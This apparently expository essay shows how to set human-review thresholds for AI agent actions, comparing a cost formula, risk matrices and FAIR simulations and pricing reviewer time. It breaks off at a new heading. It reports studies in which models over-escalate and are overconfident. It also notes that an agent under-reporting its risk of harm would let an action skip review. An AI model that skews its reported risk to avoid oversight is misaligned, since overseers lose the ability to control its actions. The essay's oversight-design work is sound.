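# Putting AI agent harms and human review time on a single cost scale

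## How a review threshold depends on the ratio of harm to review cost

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal by acting on other systems, for example by searching a database, editing a file, sending an email or paying an invoice. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, says that there is no generally agreed definition, but that agents usually plan, decide and act over several steps with some independence. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that they do so with little or no human oversight.

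Companies restore some of that oversight by requiring a person to approve certain actions. Each review may prevent a harm, but it also takes someone's time. Comparing the two requires a common unit for things as different as a leaked address, a lost customer, an injured bystander and two minutes of an employee's attention. Most of the difficulty is in finding their values in that unit. The rule that uses these values is short, and stating it first shows what they are for.

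### Approval gates

An approval gate is software that checks an agent's requested action before it runs. Huang and Zhou (2026) describe a three-stage gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. Deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person reviews any action that neither set of rules covers.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a gate of this sort, with one more list. It checks each requested action against deny rules, then "ask" rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A developer might allow the agent to run tests and deny any command that begins with "git push", which would publish code to a shared server. In manual mode, a command that needs approval and matches no rule brings up a prompt with the command, a short description and a choice between yes and no. The program enforces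 the rules, so instructions to the model can change what it attempts but not what the gate allows. Developers who build their own agents on the same software can write a function, called a callback, to decide requests that the rules don't settle. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, has a gate with the same three lists in the order deny, allow, ask, so an allow rule overrides an ask rule, the reverse of Claude Code.

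IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as deleting data, sending communications or making payments, and for unusual behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula under which an agent escalates to a person if its confidence falls below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the action costs more than a spending limit. These criteria are sensible, but none of them puts a price on the harm. The confidence threshold is the same for a small refund as for a database change. The criteria also don't help much with the dilemma Huang and Zhou describe, where too many prompts lead people to click "approve" by reflex and too few let irreversible damage through. To decide how many prompts are too many, an operator has to compare the cost of a review with the harm it prevents.

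### The threshold

Suppose a retailer's customer-support agent performs 10,000 actions a month, consisting of refunds, order changes, e-mails, and edits to the order database. Each review takes an employee two minutes, which costs $2 at $60 an hour. Adding a provisional $1 for the time the customer and the agent spend waiting brings the review cost, c, to $3. Reviewing every action would cost $30,000 a month and take 333 hours of reviewers' time.

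Reviewers miss things. Let the catch rate, d, be the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops when shown them, and suppose it is 0.5. (An operator can measure it by planting known errors among the requests, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends; here it is an assumption.)

Now consider one action. It has some probability p of doing harm, and the harm, if it happens, has a price L. If the action runs without review, the expected loss is the probability times the price:

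p × L

If the action goes to review, the retailer pays c whatever happens. The reviewer stops a harmful action with probability d, so a share 1 − d of the expected loss remains:

c + (1 − d) × p × L

Review is the cheaper course when this total is smaller than p × L. Subtracting (1 − d) × p × L from both sides leaves

c < p × d × L

The right-hand side is the harm that the review prevents, on average. Dividing by d × L gives the review threshold, the probability of harm above which an action should go to a person:

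p* = c / (d × L)

For the retailer the thresholds come out as follows.

| What goes wrong | Harm price L | L divided by c | Review threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $50 refund that nobody was owed | $50 | about 17 | 12% |
| Deletion of live order data | $5,000 | about 1,700 | 0.12% |
| An e-mail that sends 500 customer records outside the company | $80,000 (a provisional $160 a record) | about 27,000 | 0.0075% |
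| A false report of a named customer to the police | no price yet | – | – |

Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of being wrong in each case that has a price. Reviewing the refund would save 50 cents on average but cost $3, so the refund should go through without review. On average, reviewing the deletion would save $50, and reviewing the e-mail would save $800.

Estimates of p are most useful in the middle of the range of L, because a fixed rule is enough at the extremes. If L is $6 or less, the threshold is at least 100% and no review can pay for itself, however unreliable the agent, so a $5 voucher belongs under an allow rule. At the other extreme, the threshold of 0.0075% is about one error in 13,000 e-mails. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the agent's error rate is that low, the retailer would need about 40,000 such e-mails in a row without a mistake, which is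 four times the agent's total number of actions in a month. Until it has evidence that strong, the retailer should put those e-mails under an ask rule.

The formula compares reviewing an action with running it without review, but leaves out the option of refusing it. With a catch rate of 0.5, half of the harmful e-mails get past the reviewer. If 1% of all e-mails are harmful, the expected loss after review is still $400 per e-mail, plus $3 for the review. A deny rule is better unless the e-mail is worth more than $403 to the retailer.

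### Why the unit need not be money

For a given catch rate, the threshold depends only on the harm-to-review ratio (L divided by c), so doubling both L and c leaves it unchanged. A reviewer's minute costs the retailer $1, so the retailer could measure harm and review cost in minutes instead of dollars. A review would take 3 minutes, a wrong refund would be equivalent to 50 minutes of reviewer time, and the threshold would still be 12%.

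Elkan (2001) states in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that multiplying every cost in a decision by the same positive number changes the unit but not the best decision. The costs can be measured in something other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness. Medicine has long used such scales. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, repeat a set of scores from earlier work on colorectal cancer: −100 for missing a cancer, −11 for treating one, −1 for treating a healthy person and 0 for leaving a healthy person untreated. These scores are enough to decide when to treat, without knowing what a point is worth in dollars. Treatment gains 89 points for someone who has the disease and loses 1 for someone who does not, so it is worthwhile once the probability of disease exceeds 1 in 90, or about 1.1%.

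The retailer can therefore also set the price by asking how many reviews it would pay for to undo one harm of this kind. For the wrong refund, the answer is about 17. People may find this easier to answer than a question about dollars, though 27,000 reviews is hard to picture. Either way, the retailer has to express the harm and the review in the same unit. Money is convenient mainly because wages and refunds are already measured in it.

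Setting the price of harm at twice its correct value halves the review threshold. How many more actions then go to review depends on how many have a probability of harm between the halved threshold and the correct one.

### Chow and Elkan

The rule is much older than AI agents. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) studied pattern recognition systems, which sort inputs into classes, and gave them the option of rejecting an input instead of classifying it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research that followed, in which a rejected case may go to a human expert. It assigns costs to a correct answer, a wrong answer and a rejection. If a correct answer costs nothing, the expected cost of answering is the probability of error times the cost of an error, and the program should reject whenever that exceeds the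 cost of a rejection. In a two-class example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, so the program should answer only if one class has a probability above 80%. It should answer whether that probability is 88% or 96%. Similarly, an approval gate only has to determine which side of the threshold an action falls on, so a rough estimate is enough for most actions.

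Chow's rule has no catch rate. It assigns each rejection a fixed cost, regardless of what the expert then does with the case. The two rules coincide when d, the catch rate in the retailer's formula, is 1. When d is 0.5, the thresholds are twice as high because the reviewer catches only half of the harm.

Elkan studied classification when some errors cost more than others. Ordinary classifiers choose the more probable class, which is right only if both errors cost the same. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a credit card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 by annoying the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains $20. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes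 about 4%. So it can be right to refuse a payment that is very probably legitimate, and the threshold depends on the amount at stake, as it does with the retailer's refund and its database.

The review decision fits into Elkan's scheme of four outcomes:

| | Action harmless | Action harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Run without review | 0 | L |
| Send to review | c | c + (1 − d) × L |

Elkan's threshold is the extra cost of treating a harmless case as harmful, divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of treating a harmful case as harmless. Reviewing a harmless action costs an extra c, and failing to review a harmful one costs an extra d × L − c. These add up to d × L, so the threshold is again c / (d × L). Elkan remarks that such a cost table has only one degree of freedom as far as the decision goes, which here is the ratio of d × L to c.

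Elkan also warns against measuring the entries from different starting points. A well-known German credit dataset came with a cost table in which refusing a loan cost 0 if the applicant would have defaulted and 1 if the applicant would have repaid. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash either way. The 1 is forgone profit, listed alongside actual losses. The retailer could make the same mistake by counting the customer's wait as a cost of review and also counting the time saved as a benefit of acting without review.

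### Where the probability comes from

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, applied the rule to language models that must either act on a prediction or hand it to a person. In their version, the model should escalate when its probability of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the model should act only when it is at least 75% sure. They gave eight models, since overtaken by newer ones, decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and film recommendations, and told them how accurate each prediction was likely to be. The stated accuracy at which a model escalated half the time was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models escalated so often that the fitted value was above 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this value.

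Telling a model the costs helped only slightly. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made the lower-cost choice in 62% of cases when the prompt didn't mention costs and in 64% when it stated that an error cost four times as much as an escalation. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 79%. The model got essentially every case right only after training on worked examples of the expected-cost calculation. This is a reason to compute the threshold in the gate, where the operator can see it, and ask the model only for an estimate of p.

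That estimate may be poor too. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found the models overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The formula assumes calibrated probabilities, meaning that 2% of the actions with an estimated risk of 2% turn out to be harmful. When the threshold is as low as the retailer's, even a small bias can change the decision. If a deletion has a 0.2% chance of doing harm but the agent reports 0.1%, it falls below the 0.12% threshold and goes unreviewed. Rothblum and Yona argue that when the threshold for treatment is 5%, a doctor who distrusts the risk estimates should lean towards treating a patient whose estimated risk is 4%, because wrongly withholding treatment does far more harm than treating needlessly. By the same reasoning, the retailer should set its threshold for deletions somewhat below 0.12%.

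### Averages

The calculation still makes two simplifications. First, it uses an average loss, L, of $5,000, although some bad deletions take ten minutes to restore from a backup and others lose a weekend's orders. Second, it gives a certain loss of $5,000 the same weight as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 million, which is reasonable for a large company but rash for a shop that the larger loss would close.

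The formula also uses a single catch rate, though reviewers are surely better at spotting some harms than others. Suppose half of the bad deletions cost $1,000 each and reviewers catch 90% of them, while the other half cost $9,000 each and look so routine that reviewers catch only 10%. The average harm is still $5,000 and the average catch rate is still 0.5. But reviewing a bad deletion now saves $900 on average, not the $2,500 used in the formula, so the correct threshold is 0.33%. Catch rates also change with workload. IMDA warns of alert fatigue, and if reviewers grow careless as requests increase, then d depends on how many actions exceed the threshold.

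### Whose losses count

It is unclear whose losses the $160 a record in the retailer's table includes. Economists use the term "standing" for whose losses count, which could be the operator's, the user's or everyone's. If only the retailer has standing, the cost of a leak covers its fines, its letters to customers and the business it loses. Counting everyone's losses adds the harm to the 500 customers, including any the retailer never hears about.

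Most of their losses have no market price, but they can be valued in two ways. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to avoid a harm, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to put up with it. The two amounts can differ widely, partly because income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. Which measure to use depends on who holds the right. If customers are entitled to have their records kept private, the appropriate measure is what they would accept to give up that right.

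Whether the false police report goes to a reviewer can depend on whose losses are counted. The retailer may lose almost nothing, while the customer may spend a night in jail or lose a job. If only the retailer's losses count, the harm could come to $6 or less, and no such report would ever be reviewed.

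## Choosing between a risk matrix and a money model

A risk matrix is a grid that rates a risk by combining a likelihood category with a severity category. It lets a retailer rate a false police report as "severe" even if the retailer can't say what the report would cost. Many organisations use matrices, including the World Health Organization for disease outbreaks and drinking water, and the standards that oil companies follow recommend them. A money model keeps the probability and the loss as numbers. For an approval gate, the choice between the two is closer than critics of matrices suggest, although a matrix that works well turns out to include monetary values.

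### A matrix for the retailer's agent

The retailer might draw up the grid below. Each boundary between bands is ten times the one before it. The score in a cell is the row number times the column number, a common way of combining them. Actions that score 9 or less run without review, an employee reviews those that score 10 to 16, and the gate blocks any that score 20 or more.

| Chance of harm | 1 Negligible (under $10) | 2 Minor ($10–$100) | 3 Moderate ($100–$1,000) | 4 Major ($1,000–$10,000) | 5 Severe (over $10,000) |
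|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Frequent (over 10%) | 5 run | 10 review | 15 review | 20 refuse | 25 refuse |
| 4 Likely (1–10%) | 4 run | 8 run | 12 review | 16 review | 20 refuse |
| 3 Possible (0.1–1%) | 3 run | 6 run | 9 run | 12 review | 15 review |
| 2 Unlikely (0.01–0.1%) | 2 run | 4 run | 6 run | 8 run | 10 review |
| 1 Rare (under 0.01%) | 1 run | 2 run | 3 run | 4 run | 5 run |

If the agent has a 2% chance of being wrong, the $50 refund scores 8 and runs, the $5,000 deletion scores 16 and goes to review, and the e-mail with 500 customer records scores 20, so the gate refuses it. The review formula leads to the same three decisions, as long as the e-mail is worth less than about $800 to the retailer. With a review cost of $3 and a catch rate of 0.5, the formula means reviewing any action with an expected loss above $6.

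### Where the scores go wrong

An agent might also change a customer's order, with a 2% chance of a $150 mistake, for an expected loss of $3. Or it might e-mail a file of 5,000 customer records to a delivery firm, with a 0.009% chance that the file goes to a stranger. At the provisional $160 a record, that leak would cost $800,000, so the expected loss is $72. The order change scores 12 on the matrix and goes to review, which costs $3 and prevents an average of $1.50 in losses. The e-mail scores 5 and runs without review, although a review would prevent an average of $36 in losses.

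Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, identified both of the faults here. One is range compression, meaning that very different risks get the same rating. The retailer's "severe" column has no upper limit, so an $800,000 leak is rated the same as an $11,000 one. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), describe a drilling matrix whose top category begins at $20 million and so also includes a $50 billion disaster on the scale of BP's Macondo blowout. Even a cell with upper limits can cover a wide range, as an action rated "likely" and "moderate" can have an expected loss of anything from $1 to $100.

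The other fault is that a smaller expected loss can rank above a larger one. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late blog, 2009) explains why no grid can avoid this entirely. On a plot of likelihood against severity, points with the same expected loss form a sloping curve, while cell borders are horizontal and vertical. Any cell the curve crosses therefore contains risks with expected losses above and below the curve's value.

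Cox therefore sets a weaker requirement, that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one. One consequence is that a top-category cell can't share an edge with a bottom-category cell. Thomas and his colleagues examined 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices, and every one broke at least one of Cox's rules.

The retailer's matrix meets the modest requirement if the "severe" column stops at $100,000 and larger harms are handled separately. Actions that run then have an expected loss of at most $10, refused actions have at least $100, and actions sent to review range from $1 to $1,000. The matrix and the formula can disagree about whether to review an action only when its expected loss is between $1 and $10. The worst such mistake is reviewing an action with an expected loss of $1, which wastes only $2.50.

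The result is fragile, though, because it depends on bands set in dollars and on cut-offs that happen to follow the lines of equal expected loss. If the retailer started reviewing at a score of 9 instead of 10, it would review a "possible, moderate" action but not a "likely, minor" one, although both cells cover expected losses from 10 cents to $10.

### Multiplying ranks

The scores of 9 and 8 in those two cells come from multiplying numbers that only express an order. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that such numbers are labels. Multiplying 3 by 2 here makes no more sense than multiplying "high" by "moderate", but the numbers make the mistake harder to notice.

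Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel show how arbitrary the product is. They scored a published drilling example with three possible accidents twice on six-point scales, once with 6 as the worst rating and once with 1 as the worst. Both conventions appear in the industry's papers. The last column below multiplies each probability by the loss they use to represent its range.

| Accident | Chance | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
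|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 20 (first priority) | 6 (second) | $1.2 million |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5–20 million | 15 (second) | 8 (third) | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | over $20 million | 12 (third) | 5 (first) | $2.5 million |

Reversing the scale so that 1 is the worst rating moves the blowout from last place to first. It also makes the retailer's 5,000-record e-mail, which now scores 5, more urgent than the order change, which scores 6. Thomas and his colleagues also found that small changes to the width of the bands could reorder the three accidents.

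Cox shows that a risk matrix can rank risks worse than a coin toss when severity rises as likelihood falls. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, each splits into "low" and "high" at 0.5, and likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 rates as medium, though their product is only 0.065, while one with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 rates as low, though their product is 0.14. In this example, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one. An AI agent's actions may well show a milder form of this inverse relationship between likelihood and severity, because operators put the tightest controls on the most dangerous actions.

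*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested whether this happens with real risks, using 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), and the "low" category held risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Yet the matrix put none of the 12 in the wrong order. Errors appeared only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the same trend. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. The test was small and its severity figures were judgements, but it suggests that the worst case is not typical.

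Categories also can't be added up, which matters for software that acts thousands of times a month. Krisper repeats an example of Cox's in which one fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would give the weekly spill the higher rating, although the small spills total 52.5 pounds a week. If the retailer's agent makes 4,000 refunds a month, each with an expected loss of $1, the retailer loses $4,000 a month on actions that the matrix rates as safe to run. Reviewing each refund would still cost more than it saved, but the total might justify fixing the agent.

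### The same e-mail in FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a money model from information security. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model*, version 3.0 (2025), divides risk into loss event frequency (how often a loss happens) and loss magnitude (how much it costs). It then divides each of these further, so that an analyst can estimate smaller and more familiar quantities.

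Suppose that each year the agent sends 6,000 of the e-mails with 500 customer records and puts the wrong outside address on one in 3,000. That makes two dangerous e-mails a year, which FAIR calls the threat event frequency. If a filter on outgoing mail misses 10% of them, a share FAIR calls the susceptibility, there are 2 × 10% = 0.2 leaks a year, or one every five years.

Loss magnitude consists of primary and secondary loss. In *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting*, a worked example about ransomware, Lefler (2026) counts responding to the incident and restoring systems as primary, and fines, lawsuits and reputational damage as secondary. As before, we assume that the retailer's total loss averages $80,000 a leak. Most leaks will cost less than the average and a few will cost far more, so we also assume that half cost under $40,000 and one in 20 costs over $277,000.

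A computer then simulates many years; Lefler runs 100,000. For each year, it draws the number of leaks from a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. It draws a cost for each leak from a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and adds up the costs. With the retailer's figures, about 82% of years would have no leak, between 4% and 5% would cost more than $100,000, and about one year in 300 would cost more than $500,000. Plotting the chance of exceeding each amount gives a loss exceedance curve, which, unlike an average, shows how likely the retailer is to lose more in a year than it could survive.

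The approval decision depends only on the average loss, which is $16,000 a year, or $2.67 an e-mail. Review is worthwhile only above $6 an e-mail, so the e-mails should be sent without it. Reviewing them all would cost $18,000 a year and prevent $8,000 of harm. But if the filter misses 30% of misaddressed e-mails instead of 10%, the average loss rises to $8 an e-mail and review becomes worthwhile. This part of the answer takes only simple arithmetic, so the simulation adds nothing to it. Measuring the filter's miss rate would help much more.

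FAIR's lower branches also fit an agent's mistakes awkwardly. The model derives susceptibility from an attacker's capability and the strength of the defences, but a mistyped address involves no attacker. The retailer would do better to send test e-mails through the filter and count how many get out.

### False precision and missing data

Critics usually object that a figure like $2.67 looks more certain than it is, whereas a rating of "rare" sounds like a judgement.

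Defenders of money models reply that an estimate can be a range. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) distinguishes accuracy from precision and calls for estimates that are "usefully precise". An analyst who estimates the filter's miss rate at 3% to 30% claims little, but still shows the retailer that its decision depends on where the true rate falls in that range.

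The words in a risk matrix are vague, which is easy to miss. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel cite an experiment in which people read guidelines defining "very likely" as a probability above 90%, and still gave the phrase probabilities from 43% to 99%. In oil industry papers, "frequent" meant more than once a year in one matrix and more than once in ten years in another.

A matrix still requires data. To rate an action as "rare", the retailer has to believe that it goes wrong less than once in 10,000 times, which is about as hard to show from experience as the error rate needed for the customer-record e-mails. People are less likely to ask for that evidence when the estimate is given as a word instead of a number.

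Still, the complaint is partly justified. JPT's *Quantitative Risk Assessments* reports that before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, a quantitative risk assessment had relied too heavily on historical data and underestimated human and organisational error. A retailer could make the same mistake by estimating its agent's error rate from last year's model, or from customers who weren't trying to trick the agent.

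The mathematical case against matrices doesn't show which method forecasts better. Cox and Thomas's team both judge matrices against an expected loss they treat as known, but the retailer has only an estimate. A fair test would compare both methods' forecasts with the losses that later occurred. Thomas's team knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, but the lack of such a study isn't evidence that simulations do.

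### How people read a matrix

Supporters mostly defend the matrix as a way of getting people to talk. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, says matrices prompt discussion, keep workshops on track and produce timely results. Practitioners made a similar defence when Bratvold presented the drilling paper at a conference in 2013. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Bratvold replied that managing risk is too important for simplicity to be the goal, although he also saw no need for elaborate simulations.

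*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw flood risks in a matrix or in a short text and answered 18 questions comparing risks, for instance before and after a protective measure. In the experiment with 1,426 people, participants averaged 7.6 correct answers with the standard matrix and 7.2 with the text, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner averaged 7.75, slightly better than with the text.

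Changing the labels had a much larger effect. Each level in these matrices stood for a risk five times greater than the level below, and the instructions said so. In the other experiment, people who saw the levels labelled 1 to 5 averaged 7.6 correct answers, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4. The advantage remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the numbers off the axis.

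Most participants were new to matrices, and none of them saw a money model, so the experiments don't show that a matrix is the better way to present a risk. They do suggest that the retailer could easily improve its matrix by labeling the tenfold bands 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Multiplying these labels would also give the same score to cells that cover the same range of expected loss. With labels from 1 to 5, such cells can score 5, 8 or 9.

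### When to use which

A matrix works well for a first sort of an agent's actions, when the retailer has dozens of action types, few records of what went wrong and only an afternoon to agree on rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends using a matrix to screen for the risks that need attention first. Most actions will fall well inside the "run" or "refuse" areas, where a better estimate wouldn't change the decision. Each band should be the same multiple of the one below it, the top band should have an upper limit, and the cut-offs should follow the lines of equal expected loss.

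A money model is better for actions near a cut-off, harms with no obvious ceiling, and small losses that recur thousands of times. It is also necessary for deciding how much review to buy, because a matrix doesn't include the cost of a review or the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a review cost $30 instead of $3, the retailer should review only actions with an expected loss above $60, but the matrix would not show that the boundary needed to move. The calculation can be simple. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises people who are short of time to make a rough numerical estimate of the essentials, or ask an experienced manager, rather than use a matrix. That seems too strict for sorting refunds from database deletions, but it is good advice for borderline cases.

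Choosing a matrix doesn't spare the retailer from comparing unlike harms. The Ministry of Defence says that one matrix can cover injuries, environmental damage, financial loss and reputation if all of them can be put in common terms, and its example of a common term is money. A project matrix in course material from Aalto University does this without saying so. Its "major" level covers an extra cost of $2–6 million, a delay of one month, and public concern that reaches the national media. Anyone who uses it has accepted that a month's delay is about as bad as losing several million dollars. (An existing approval policy contains exchange rates of the same kind, and it is possible to work backwards to them.)

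The retailer therefore puts a price on the false police report as soon as it chooses a column for it, because the boundary between "minor" and "moderate" is $100. At a 2% chance of error, the action runs without review if the retailer rates the harm "minor" but goes to a person if it rates the harm "moderate".

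## What a minute of a reviewer's time costs

So far, the retailer's formula has assumed that a review costs $3, made up of $2 for two minutes of the reviewer's time at $60 an hour and $1 for waiting. US wage data give a better basis for the $2. A retail customer-service worker earns less than $20 an hour, and most of the difference between that and $60 comes from costs other than wages.

| Layer | Assumption for the retailer | Adds to a two-minute review | Total so far |
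|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $17.96 an hour | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Benefits and overhead | As much again as the wage | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Specialist premium | A security analyst does one review in ten | $0.29 | $1.49 |
| Regaining the interrupted task | 40 seconds | $0.50 | $1.99 |
| Shadow price of attention | Reviewers have time to spare | $0.00 | $1.99 |

The total is close enough to $2 that the retailer's earlier figures do not need to change. The last two layers are the least certain, and the shadow price can exceed all the other layers combined.

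### From the wage to the hourly cost

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* puts the median wage for this work at $21.53 an hour in May 2025, and at $17.96 in retail. Employers also pay for benefits, which cost private employers $14.07 an hour on top of $32.82 in wages in June 2026, according to the bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). At the same ratio of benefits to wages, a retail representative would cost an employer about $26 an hour.

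The US health department (HHS) goes further. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) advises analysts who lack better data to double the wage to cover benefits, rent, utilities, supplies and supervision. That gives $35.92 an hour, or 60 cents a minute. Doubling is generous for a single extra review, which doesn't require more office space, but reasonable for a retailer that has to hire more reviewers to keep up.

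Any trained employee can judge a refund, but judging a change to a live database takes someone who understands the database. The bureau's *Information Security Analysts* gives a median wage of $62.11 an hour for that kind of specialist. At double that wage, two minutes cost $4.14. If one review in ten needs an analyst, the average review costs 29 cents more.

The gate should use the cost of the person who will do the review, though the average is fine for a budget. With recovery time and waiting included, a review costs $2.60 if a customer-service employee does it and $6.52 if an analyst does. The review threshold for deleting order data then rises from 0.12% to 0.26%. A report to the police might need a lawyer, whose time Kearsley prices at $149.16 an hour, or about $5 for two minutes.

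### Getting back to the interrupted task

Articles about office work often claim that people need 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption. At the retailer's average of 75 cents a minute, which includes specialists, those 23 minutes would add $17 to every review and raise the threshold for a $50 refund from 12% to about 80%.

The 23-minute figure comes from Gloria Mark, who studies how people work in offices. It measures how long people stayed away from an interrupted task, not how long they took to regain focus. She told Gallup that people resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. They spent that time on about two other pieces of work. The 2008 paper that people usually cite for the figure doesn't contain it, as NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) points out.

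*The Cost of Interrupted Work*, by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, reports that people finished interrupted tasks faster and equally well, but with more stress, frustration and effort, which makes it hard to price interruptions by lost time. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, a 2010 working paper, instead reports longer times and no effect on stress. Neither paper gives a recovery time for an approval prompt, so the 40 seconds in the table is a guess. The retailer could replace it by logging the time between a reviewer's decision and their next action in the work they had left. If the true figure is anywhere from zero to three minutes, the whole review, including waiting, costs between $2.49 and $4.73. Doing ten reviews in one sitting would cut the recovery cost to 5 cents per review, but customers would wait longer.

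A method from Horvitz and Apacible's *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003) can take in stress as well as lost time. The two Microsoft researchers asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid a given disruption, such as a phone call or an on-screen alert, in different states of attention. A program then estimated which state the person was probably in from their keyboard and mouse activity, their calendar, a microphone and a camera. The expected cost of interruption (ECI) is the average of the dollar amounts, weighted by those probabilities:

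ECI = Σⱼ p(Aⱼ | E) × u(Dᵢ, Aⱼ)

Here Aⱼ is a state of attention, E is the evidence from the sensors, Dᵢ is the kind of disruption, and u is what the person would pay to avoid that disruption in that state. Suppose a reviewer at the retailer is on the phone to a customer with a probability of 20%, writing a reply with a probability of 30%, and between tasks with a probability of 50%. She would pay $1.50, 50 cents and 10 cents respectively to avoid an approval prompt. The expected cost is

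0.2 × $1.50 + 0.3 × $0.50 + 0.5 × $0.10 = $0.50

This figure would replace the 50 cents of recovery time in the table, since adding the two would count much of the same loss twice. The two differ somewhat, because the reviewer's answer reflects her own annoyance, while the retailer pays for her lost minutes. Choosing between them is therefore partly a choice about standing, or whose costs count.

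The models predicted the cost of interruptions moderately well. Two people each watched five hours of video of themselves at work and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. A separate model for each person, trained on most of that person's data, picked the right level 73% of the time for one and 64% for the other, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common level. The test cases were two-second slices drawn at random from the same sessions as the training data, which probably inflated the accuracy. When Horvitz and Apacible applied each person's model to the other, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, worse than always guessing the most common level.

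A retailer trying to save part of a 50-cent cost doesn't need cameras, because its phone system already tracks who is on a call. Holding prompts until the call ends would avoid the most expensive interruptions.

### When reviewers are fully booked

The retailer pays a wage for each hour of review. When there are more useful reviews than hours to do them, an hour is worth more than the wage, because each review displaces another that would have prevented some harm. The shadow price of attention is the value of that displaced review.

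Suppose the retailer's staff have time for 1,000 reviews a month, but 1,500 actions pass the $3 test. A review would prevent an average of $50 of harm for 300 of these actions, $20 for another 500, and $10 for the remaining 700, which are order changes. The staff should review the first two groups and 200 of the order changes. One more review slot would then prevent $10 of harm, less $1 for waiting, so its shadow price is $9. This replaces the $2 of labour in the review cost, c, which rises from $3 to $10.

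At that price, the threshold rises from 12% to 40% for a $50 refund and from 0.12% to 0.4% for deleting order data. If reviewing an action would prevent $6 of harm, the action passes the ordinary test, but the review would displace an order change worth $10.

If the shadow price stays this high, the retailer has reason to hire more reviewers, because another 500 reviews would cost $1,500 and prevent $5,000 of harm. New customer-service staff usually need two to four weeks of training, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the retailer could relieve the shortage within a couple of months. A shortage of security analysts would last longer. At quiet times, a review by someone who would otherwise be idle costs less than their wage.

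Some companies already make a rough version of this adjustment. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that when staffing is tight, OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can change the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate to a person. The paper also derives a price for one person's attention when several agents share it. Its agents need information from that person, but the simplest case also applies to approvals. If two agents can do nothing until the person responds, the price of sharing is the cost per period of delaying the less urgent one, multiplied by the extra periods it waits. For example, if the person is free half the time and a period of delay costs 4 for one agent and 1 for the other, the less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 2. In 864 simulated cases, a policy based on such prices cut total costs by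 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

A retailer that ignores the shortage may not notice a queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) says that reviewers can check every output properly only if the number of outputs multiplied by the time a proper review takes is no more than their available time. Otherwise, some outputs go unreviewed or each one gets less attention, and either way reviewers catch fewer errors. Staff who fit 1,500 two-minute reviews into the time for 1,000 have 80 seconds for each. The labour cost per review falls by a third, which looks like an improvement if nobody measures the catch rate.

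### How many dangerous commands people catch

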